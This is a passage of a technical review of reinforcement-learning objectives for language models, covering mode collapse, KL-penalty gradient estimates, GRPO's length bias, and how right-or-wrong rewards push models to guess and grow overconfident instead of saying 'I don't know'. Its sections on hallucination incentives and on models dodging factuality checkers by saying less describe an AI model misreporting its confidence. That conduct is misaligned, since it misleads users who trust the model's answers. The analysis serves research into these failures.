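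where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they keep their reference proportions, just as they do under reverse KL. The correct answer that was 100 times rarer stays 100 times rarer.

When rewards differ, forward KL preserves much more variety than reverse KL. Suppose two responses have equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0.9. At $\beta = 0.01$, solving for $\Lambda$ gives them probabilities of about 95% and 5%, a ratio of 20, compared with 22,000 under reverse KL. At $\beta = 0.001$ the ratio is about 200. The ratio grows roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$ under forward KL and exponentially in $1/\beta$ under reverse KL. A forward penalty can reduce collapse considerably, but a weak one still leaves most of the probability on the top-scoring response.

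*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, still attributes GRPO's loss of variety to reverse KL and proposes to approximate forward KL minimization instead. Its method builds a target distribution over each group of sampled answers and moves the policy towards it, which differs from using forward KL to penalize distance from the reference model. Because the method changes both the target and the direction of the KL divergence, better results wouldn't show which change was responsible.

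### Correcting the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target by adjusting the rewards. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses above it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor $z$. Every response above the threshold then receives the anchor's reward plus a bonus for being rarer than the anchor:

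$$b(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

In the formula for $\pi^*$, this bonus cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all good responses end up equally likely. The bonus can be small. At $\beta = 0.01$, 0.046 is enough to cancel a 100-to-1 ratio between two responses' probabilities under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

In the simplest language-model test, Qwen2.5-3B had to give a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Any correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often while keeping the correct format.

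The results on realistic tasks were less dramatic. Qwen3-1.7B was trained with a reward model on user conversations, then used to generate ten responses to each of a set of creative prompts. The table gives an estimate of how many of the ten were distinct (standard error roughly 0.25) and the score from a separate reward model.

| Training | Distinct responses out of 10 | Score from separate reward model |
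|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 1.32 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 3.88 | 1.28 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 4.14 | 1.45 |
| MARA with forward KL | 4.62 | 1.60 |

MARA with forward KL did best on both measures, but ordinary training had hardly reduced the number of distinct responses. The variety of word sequences rose during ordinary training, from 0.41 to about 0.50. A measure of variety based on meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and MARA didn't restore it. In a search for drug molecules, MARA raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, with similar structural variety overall.

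MARA's target may work poorly for long responses. The bonus increases with every nat by which a response is less likely than the anchor, and two correct 500-token solutions can easily differ by 100 nats. At $\beta = 0.01$, that difference changes the bonus by 1.0, as much as the reward for being correct. Rambling or oddly worded solutions could then get large bonuses if they pass the threshold. The creative-writing scores show no sign of this problem, but a checker that tests only the final answer would not prevent it.

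### Narrowing that the target distribution does not explain

The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), states that the objective induces collapse regardless of the optimization algorithm. The experiment with 1 and 2 fits this claim poorly. Both answers earned the same reward, so the target distribution keeps them in their original proportions at any penalty strength. Yet most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, and the others settled on 2. Chance differences in the answers sampled early in training could have pushed a run towards either answer.

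Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in the learning dynamics. They consider a policy with a separate logit for each outcome, trained by gradient ascent on expected reward without a penalty. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, here its reward minus the policy's average reward. They derive

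$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j$$

Two correct answers have the same advantage, which is positive as long as the policy still makes mistakes. The policy samples the more common answer more often, so training reinforces it more often and the gap between their probabilities grows.

For example, suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 30% and 10% for two correct answers and 60% for a wrong one. Solving the equations shows that the ratio between the correct answers' probabilities rises from 3 to about 8 at 90% accuracy, 24 at 99% and 74 at 99.9%. The target distribution under a KL penalty would have kept the ratio at 3 throughout.

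Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call collapse inevitable whatever the regularization. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes. Their equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which lowers the effective reward of an answer whose probability has grown more than that of other answers, and so eventually restores the original ratio between them. A weak penalty might need far longer than a real training run to do this. The two analyses are therefore compatible, because GX-Chen and colleagues describe the end point with a penalty, while Sinha and colleagues describe a path that can move away from it for a long time.

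A small grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows the difference. Two destinations carried the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. They trained the policy with GRPO and an entropy bonus. If such a bonus covers entire paths, the optimal policy takes all 42 with equal probability and reaches the first destination 83% of the time. The trained policy reached it nearly 100% of the time, although it had found both destinations early in training.

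Their correction divides each outcome's reward by the share of the sampled group that reached it. They tested it with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have a known set of valid answers. The model found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers in the benchmark's three domains after ordinary GRPO, and 44%, 90% and 61% with the correction. The correction changes both the optimum and the training dynamics, so we can't tell from these gains which of the two had limited variety before.

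Results from repeated attempts also test the two analyses. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how RLVR often improves a model's accuracy on one attempt while reducing its chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts. This reduction can't happen on a training problem at the optimum, because the target distribution raises the total probability of correct answers, and with independent attempts the chance of at least one success depends only on that total. Sinha and colleagues' equation doesn't predict the reduction either, since expected reward never falls along the path it describes. The explanation must involve something both analyses leave out, such as parameters shared between problems or poor transfer to new ones.

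### When variety and accuracy collapse together

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study a more severe failure. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five RLVR recipes, two of which penalized divergence from a reference model. Accuracy rose for a while under all five recipes, then dropped abruptly. An analysis of the optimum can't explain the drop, because a less accurate policy earns less reward.

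Huang and colleagues' theory concerns *strategies*, groups of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups largely matched recognizable solution methods. The first theorem states that GRPO and two related algorithms will probably concentrate nearly all of a prompt's probability on one strategy, provided that accuracy stays above zero and below 100%. The theorem also assumes a very small learning rate and long responses. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 2,000-token responses would roughly meet these conditions. The second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy on varied problems. Huang and colleagues conclude that training uses up the model's strategies until it can't sustain its accuracy.

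The evidence for the second theorem is fairly weak. Every model tested satisfied the bound, but the bound contains an unspecified constant, which makes it hard to violate. The evidence offered for the wider account is an index of how similarly training acts on different responses. The index crossed a warning threshold before accuracy fell, which is a new consequence of the theory and could be useful to developers. Its value as a forecast depends on how often it also crosses the threshold in runs where accuracy doesn't fall.

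According to a third theorem, KL penalties fail when the reward gap between the best strategy and the next is large compared with $\beta$. This is the unequal-reward result again, with each strategy treated as a single action. Suppose a strategy's reward is its success rate, and two equally common strategies succeed 90% and 80% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, the gap of 0.1 makes the better one about 22,000 times as likely. But the checker scores individual answers. If the policy can learn to avoid failed attempts within each strategy, the optimal ratio is only $0.9/0.8$, or about 1.1. The prediction therefore depends on whether the policy can learn to carry out the weaker strategy correctly, which the objective doesn't determine.

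### The misattribution of text-davinci-002's behaviour

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022), one of the best-known early accounts of mode collapse in language models, got the cause wrong. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. The tuned model gave nearly the same noncommittal reply every time it was asked "Are bugs real?", with many tokens above 99% probability. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, choosing 42 slightly more often, while the tuned model chose 97 far more often than other numbers. Raising the sampling temperature, which normally makes output more varied, changed little at first and then produced nonsense.

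The post originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. Janus later added a correction, after several credible sources reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had said publicly that its deployed models used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" training method. Janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none had questioned the assumption that it was trained with RLHF. The assumption was appealing partly because it made theoretical sense that reinforcement learning would reduce variety.

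That reasoning was valid, but it wrongly assumed that OpenAI had used the objective in the argument. Janus still cites other models in which RLHF does seem to have caused collapse. The random numbers gave a hint of the mistake. If the reward didn't favour any number, the RLHF optimum would have kept 42 in first place, but the tuned model's ranking seemed unrelated to the base model's. RLHF could still have explained this if the reward model happened to score 97 slightly higher, since at $\beta = 0.01$ an advantage of 0.007 is enough to overturn a two-to-one preference.

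The same reply would have worked for any favourite number, so the outputs alone could not have exposed the mistake. Explaining a behaviour after the fact shows that an objective could have produced it, but several training methods may produce the same behaviour. Identifying which one was used requires a record of the model's training or a comparison of the same model before and after a known training stage, and Janus had neither for text-davinci-002.

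## Right-or-wrong rewards: guessing and overconfidence

RLVR typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p$, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a model with a 5% chance of correctly guessing a minor politician's birth year averages 0.05 by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance. We would therefore expect models trained this way to guess when they should abstain.

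### Confidence thresholds

The incentive changes if a wrong answer costs $L$ points. Answering then beats abstaining when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$ if the penalty for a wrong answer is $L = t/(1-t)$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$ on average, one with a 75% chance scores 0, and one with a 90% chance scores 0.6. Awarding $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for errors creates the same threshold.

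In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose stating such thresholds in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, which would set the threshold at two thirds. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives the correct penalty of 3.

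### Why pretrained models make up facts

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) in two parts that rest on different assumptions. The first concerns pretraining, before any alignment objective applies.

A *calibrated* model is right 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 70%. Suppose the training text states the birthdays of many obscure people, and the model starts a sentence about someone whose birthday it has never seen. A calibrated model will state a birthday about as often as the text does, but it has 365 dates to choose from, so the one it states will almost always be wrong.

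The theorem turns the language model into a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}}$ be the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. Then the share of the model's own output that is wrong satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{\text{number of valid statements}}{\text{number of errors}} - \delta$$

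where $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the classifier's threshold. For facts with no pattern, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples should get at least 18% wrong, once the theorem's correction terms are subtracted.

The theorem assumes error-free training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real data to make more errors. The result about one-off facts also assumes that correct answers are random and independent of one another, and that each fact can be written in only one way. An earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out prompts and abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it also had no independent notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia counted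 as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia.

The bound assumes calibration, which later training can break. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense. The bound therefore doesn't show that aligned models must hallucinate. The theory is also hard to refute, because it allows for separate causes of error. Most publications are mentioned in several places, so few should count as one-off facts, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor internal representation, one of those separate causes, could be to blame.

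### Why later training leaves them in place

The second part applies the guessing argument to benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being correct. The proof assumes that every response scores 0 or 1, abstentions score 0, and some available response is correct.

A benchmark doesn't train a model, so the argument also assumes that developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores. That is plausible, but no theorem establishes how strong the effect is. Kalai and colleagues support the argument with a survey of ten popular benchmarks, of which nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. RLVR doesn't require the assumption about developers, because its grading rule is the reward.

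Two OpenAI models from 2025 show the problem with measuring models by accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 2.6% of the time and GPT-5-mini 63.2%. (OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* gives 1% and 52% from a separate run.) o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, with 20.6% against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But it gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, and GPT-5-mini to 20.8%. If a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 1, o4-mini would score −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

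### Refusals before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested reinforcement learning with this reward. They trained four Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The prompts invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so that reply never received a reward. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as problems with a key number deleted.

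Refusal rates fell after training for every model on all three test sets. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate on one set of word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The rates after training were below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test set, and 16% in the other.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned a reward of 1. The refusal rate on the same word problems rose to between 79% and 85% for the three larger models, but only to 4% for the smallest. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but by 10 in one case. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) report similar gains for a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward that also depends on whether the model identifies the missing information.

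This remedy changes the data as well as the scoring. It still gives no reward for answering "I don't know" to a hard question that has an answer. A model trained this way learns to recognize defective questions, but guessing at obscure facts still earns it more reward on average than saying "I don't know".

### Changing the scoring rule

The closest approach to changing only the scoring rule in training is by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $R = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is $R - (q - R)^2$. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

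$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The best confidence to state is therefore $p$, and an answer that is more likely to be right still earns more. The logarithmic score, another standard measure, would not work here because it could reward a wrong answer more than an honest attempt. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0, which is more than the average of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ for an answer with an even chance of being right, stated with confidence 0.5.

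Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions about a set of paragraphs, sometimes after removing the relevant ones. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE on the training task | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
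| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward reduced ECE on the training task, where accuracy had risen, and increased it elsewhere. On the training task, the trained model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, and its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. A model whose stated confidence was always 100% would produce the same figures. The derivation only partly predicts this result. Stated confidence doesn't affect the ordinary reward, so the objective neither penalises overconfidence nor rewards it.

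The two trained models also differed in that only one had learned to state its confidence during training. Giving the other model the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty at test time lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, which rules out the test prompt as the main cause of the difference in calibration. A control model that practised stating its confidence without being scored on it would better isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

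Kalai and colleagues changed only the scoring rule stated in the prompt, without further training. When the rule gave no points for abstaining and no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of SimpleQA questions instead of 63.2%. Accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, so only about 9% of the additional guesses were right. Four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored better by never answering. Models evidently respond to a stated incentive, but this experiment can't show that their training rewards taught them to guess.

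### Calibration under RLVR

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after post-training. Those questions offered no way to abstain, so the decline isn't evidence that the model guesses instead of saying "I don't know". It fits a related argument in *SanSi* (2026) about models that choose between options. If the evidence favours A over B by 60% to 40%, choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns an average reward of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, while always choosing A earns 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the probability of choosing A towards 1, although A is right only 60% of the time. *SanSi* removes this incentive by subtracting the chosen option's probability from the reward.

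In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) present a proof that RLVR causes overconfidence. They argue that the optimum concentrates on a single correct response, although they concede in the appendix that any mixture of correct responses is equally good. Either way, a policy that is certain and always right is perfectly calibrated, so overconfidence requires questions that the model gets wrong. For those, they give only an informal argument that certainty carries over to similar prompts.

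Their measurements are mixed too. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks. They also report positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Source of confidence | Training | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| Token probabilities | GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
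| Stated by the model | None | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| Stated by the model | GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |

Calibration measured by ECE improved for both measures of confidence, and only PCE for token probabilities got worse. PCE as the paper defines it cannot exceed ECE, but here it does, so Ma and colleagues presumably averaged over only the overconfident groups. That average can rise simply because mildly overconfident groups drop out.

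According to a second proof, training for accuracy and training for calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Correct responses tend to have higher confidence, so making them more likely raises average confidence, which was already too high. But the proof treats accuracy as fixed when calculating how calibration changes. Suppose correct responses have a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% raises average confidence from 0.85 to 0.86, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.35 to 0.26. If calibration error is the square of this gap and each response has its own parameter, the two goals never conflict.

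There seems to be a trade-off in practice. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with Damani and colleagues' reward, accuracy was lower than under GRPO on all five benchmarks. Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer before its confidence. The reasoning tokens receive only the reward for correctness, while the confidence tokens receive a separate reward for being close to a target. The target is halfway between the sampled group's success rate and the result for that answer, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If six of eight answers are correct, the target is 0.875 for a correct answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

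With Qwen3-8B, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the combined reward. Without the separation, DCPO's results worsened to 57.3% and 0.258, which is good evidence that the separation helps. The optimality theorem doesn't quite apply, because it requires a proper scoring rule (one that makes honest probabilities optimal) and DCPO uses absolute error. In the example with six correct answers, a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best to state 0.875 every time instead of the honest 0.75.

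### When the forecast was made

The mathematics is much older than language models. Glenn Brier published his score in 1950, C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970, and several exams, including earlier versions of the SAT, deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Anyone could have applied the argument to language models as soon as developers began training them with right-or-wrong rewards, and someone may well have.

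Overconfidence after post-training had been observed before the 2025 papers appeared, so they did not predict it. Damani and colleagues cite the GPT-4 report and 2019 work on machine translation, and Shi and colleagues published their refusal rates in May 2025, four months before Kalai and colleagues' preprint. The forecast that a Brier term would restore calibration with little loss of accuracy is closer to a prediction of something new, although the proof and the experiment appeared together. Neither derivation relies on a parameter fitted to the observations.

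### How much a model will guess

The derivation gives the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose a model abstains 90% of the time on a class of questions and guesses otherwise. If 5% of its guesses are right and it can't tell which, the RLHF formula multiplies the odds of guessing by $e^{0.05/\beta}$. The optimal guessing rate is 100% without a KL penalty, 94% at $\beta = 0.01$, and 15% at $\beta = 0.1$.

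Training may also fall far short of the optimum. In GRPO, the reward provides no gradient if every answer in a group scores 0, and in this example a group of eight contains a correct guess only about 4% of the time. The pressure against abstaining may come mostly from easier questions, where some sampled answers are correct and "I don't know" receives the same negative advantage as a mistake. How much this reduces abstention on harder questions depends on the network.

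This leaves room for some abstention, such as the 16% refusal rate that remained in one of Shi and colleagues' tests. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) would be a stronger counterexample if its reward scored abstentions as badly as errors, as the forecast requires. Its models learned to abstain when uncertain under a reward of 0 or 1 based on retrieved documents, but a checker that only looks for false claims would pass a response that makes none.

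Rewards that discourage false claims can make a model's answers less useful. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to avoid hallucinations by giving less information, so the researchers had to add countermeasures.

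## When the code does not optimize the written objective

The formula for $\pi^*$ is useful for forecasting only if training steps follow, on average, the gradient of the written objective. Training programs sometimes follow a different gradient because of where a programmer put a term or what the loss is divided by. Researchers have found such mismatches in the KL penalty, in GRPO's treatment of long responses, and possibly in runs with random rewards.

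### Three estimates of the KL divergence

The KL divergence of a language model is a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the responses they have sampled. Let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled response $y$. A blog post by John Schulman, a co-inventor of PPO, compares three estimates:

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 (\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

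The averages of $k_1$ and $k_3$ over the policy's own responses equal $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ exactly, while the average of $k_2$ is close to it only when the two distributions are similar. In the earlier example, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a policy that gives each answer 0.5, $k_1$ is −0.59 for the first answer and 1.61 for the second, and $k_3$ is 0.21 and 0.81. Both average 0.51, the true divergence, while $k_2$ averages 0.73. Many programmers prefer $k_3$ to $k_1$ because it varies much less from sample to sample.

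A good estimate of the divergence doesn't necessarily have the right gradient. Changing the model's parameters affects the average of an estimate $k$ in two ways, because it changes the value of $k$ for each response and also how often the policy produces that response:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k\, \nabla \log \pi(y)]$$

If a programmer adds $k$ to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed and computes only the first term. If the programmer subtracts $k$ from the reward instead, the reinforcement learning algorithm treats $k$ as a constant and computes only the second.

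Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what the loss placement does to each estimate, using freshly sampled responses:

- The gradient of $k_1$ is $\nabla \log \pi(y)$. Its average is $\sum_y \pi(y) \nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$. The penalty therefore does nothing on average, however large $\beta$ is.
- The gradient of $k_2$ is $k_1 \nabla \log \pi(y)$. Its average is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reverse KL that RLHF is meant to penalize. The worst of the three estimates of the value thus has the right gradient.
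- The gradient of $k_3$ is $(1-u)\nabla \log \pi(y)$. The first part averages zero, which leaves $-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \nabla \log \pi(y)$, the gradient of the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$.

Moving $k_1$ into the reward makes its gradient correct, because this placement omits only a term that averages to zero. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the corresponding result for $k_3$ is the gradient of the reverse KL minus the gradient of the forward KL. This update therefore penalizes the reverse KL and rewards the forward KL.

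The table applies these gradients to the earlier two-answer example, where the right answer B has a reference probability of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Estimate and placement | What the update penalizes on average | Probability of B after full training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | reverse KL | 0.45 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | reverse KL | 0.45 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | forward KL | 0.59 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | nothing | 1 |
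| $k_3$ in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | 1 |

The last row describes the most dangerous choice. Suppose a response has become ten times rarer under the policy than under the reference model. Its $k_1$ is −2.3, so subtracting $\beta k_1$ from the reward gives the response a bonus, which helps to restore its probability. But its $k_3$ is 6.7, so subtracting $\beta k_3$ penalizes the response and makes it rarer still. Because the forward KL has no upper limit, the gain from pushing a response's probability toward zero has no upper limit either.

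GRPO adds $k_3$ to the loss, so the formula for $\pi^*$ does not describe GRPO's optimum. When rewards differ, GRPO's forward KL penalty preserves more variety than the formula implies.

Even this is a simplification, because most programs compute the estimates token by token. A penalty in the loss then doesn't account for how each token affects later ones. If the first word of a response leads to text on which the policy and the reference model differ greatly, the penalty on that text does nothing to discourage the word. Tang and Munos point out that, when computed this way, $k_2$ gives only part of the correct gradient and $k_3$ doesn't give the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

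### Tests of the KL gradients

Tang and Munos first tested the estimates on a policy with 100 possible actions. When the only goal was to reduce the KL divergence from a target, the policy trained with $k_1$ in the loss drifted at random and the divergence grew. When they added a reward, training with $k_3$ in the loss led to the forward-KL optimum instead of $\pi^*$.

In language models, the consequences depended on how far the policy was from the reference model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics problems reached about the same reward at a given divergence with $k_3$ in the loss as with the correct gradient. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. With $k_1$ in the loss, the model moved further from the reference model for the same reward, whatever the value of $\beta$. Tang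 and Munos also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the policy started much further from its reference. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while $k_3$ in the loss made little progress.

Shah and colleagues compared $k_1$ and $k_3$, but not $k_2$, in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1, then tested the models on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology.

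With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value of $\beta$. With $k_1$ in the loss, the stable runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the derivation implies, but some Qwen runs and most Llama runs became unstable. A gradient that averages zero still adds noise to each step, and Shah and colleagues suspect this noise caused the instability.

The other two configurations were stable, and $k_1$ in the reward gave better results than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on the mathematics tests and 19% higher on the science tests. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. Adding the same estimate to both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, and doing this with either estimate also gave better results than $k_3$ in the loss.

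These scores don't establish that $k_1$ in the reward did better because its gradient is correct. Weaker penalties gave higher scores in both stable configurations, and in a separate test on code, the model trained with no penalty did best. The same $\beta$ can restrain the policy by different amounts in the two configurations, so $k_1$ in the reward may have done better partly because it restrained the policy less. But training without a penalty was unstable when the responses came from an older copy of the policy, a common way to speed up large runs. Both $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss stabilized it, although neither has an exact gradient in that setting.

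Tang and Munos worked from published pseudocode and open-source programs before any anomaly had been seen, using calculus that is decades old. Shah and colleagues' runs, published six months later, confirmed that $k_1$ in the loss doesn't work as a penalty. For $k_3$ in the reward, the derivation and the collapse appeared in the same paper, so it is unclear which came first. Analysing the update that the code actually performs corrects the prediction of what the penalty does, but it doesn't predict how much noise a model can tolerate or which penalty will give the best test scores.

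### Dividing by the length of the response

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero produced longer and longer responses as it was trained with GRPO. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its own reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) identified another possible cause in the loss function.

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group. On the first update after sampling, response $i$, with advantage $A_i$ and $|y_i|$ tokens, therefore contributes

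$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i)$$

to the gradient. The gradient of expected reward has no division by $|y_i|$. If one answer in four is correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. GRPO then applies a weight of −0.0058 to each token of a 100-token wrong answer, but only −0.00058 to each token of a 1,000-token one. Long wrong answers lose less probability than short wrong ones, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be longer. For correct answers the division has the opposite effect, because short ones get the larger boost. Whether the average response gets longer thus depends partly on how often the model is wrong.

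Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards causes a second distortion. If four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the weight of every answer. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the weight triples. Very easy and very hard questions therefore have more influence than they would if training maximized the average reward.

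Both divisions appear in GRPO's published loss, but the mismatch between PPO's formula and its code is harder to spot. The formula doesn't divide by response length, yet Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked did. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response length and drops the division by the standard deviation. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with each loss on competition mathematics, responses at first got longer under both as the reward rose. Under ordinary GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while under Dr. GRPO they grew much less. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. A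 3-billion-parameter Llama model also wrote shorter responses under Dr. GRPO.

This is good evidence for the derivation, because the difference appeared in the wrong answers, as the algebra implied. But Dr. GRPO changes two things, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the length division. Responses also grew somewhat under the corrected loss, which must have another cause. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the bias contributes to the trend seen in R1-Zero.

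*RL in Name Only?* (2025) independently reached the same result and tested it with a simpler fine-tuning method. A model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones, which fits the claim that the penalty on wrong answers makes outputs longer. The bias doesn't seem to affect every measurement. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models only on correct or only on incorrect responses, and the accuracy trends were the same with the corrected loss.

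Researchers had seen responses growing longer for months before Liu and colleagues explained why, although GRPO's designers had published the loss in 2024 and the derivation takes one line. The explanation also led to a new prediction, that removing the division by response length would shorten wrong answers in particular. Anyone who differentiated the actual loss could have predicted the direction of this bias without training a model.

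### Training on random rewards

Suppose a program ignores the answer and rewards each response with 1 or 0 by tossing a coin. The advantage $A_i$ is then independent of what the response contains, and the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i)] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(y_i)] = 0$$

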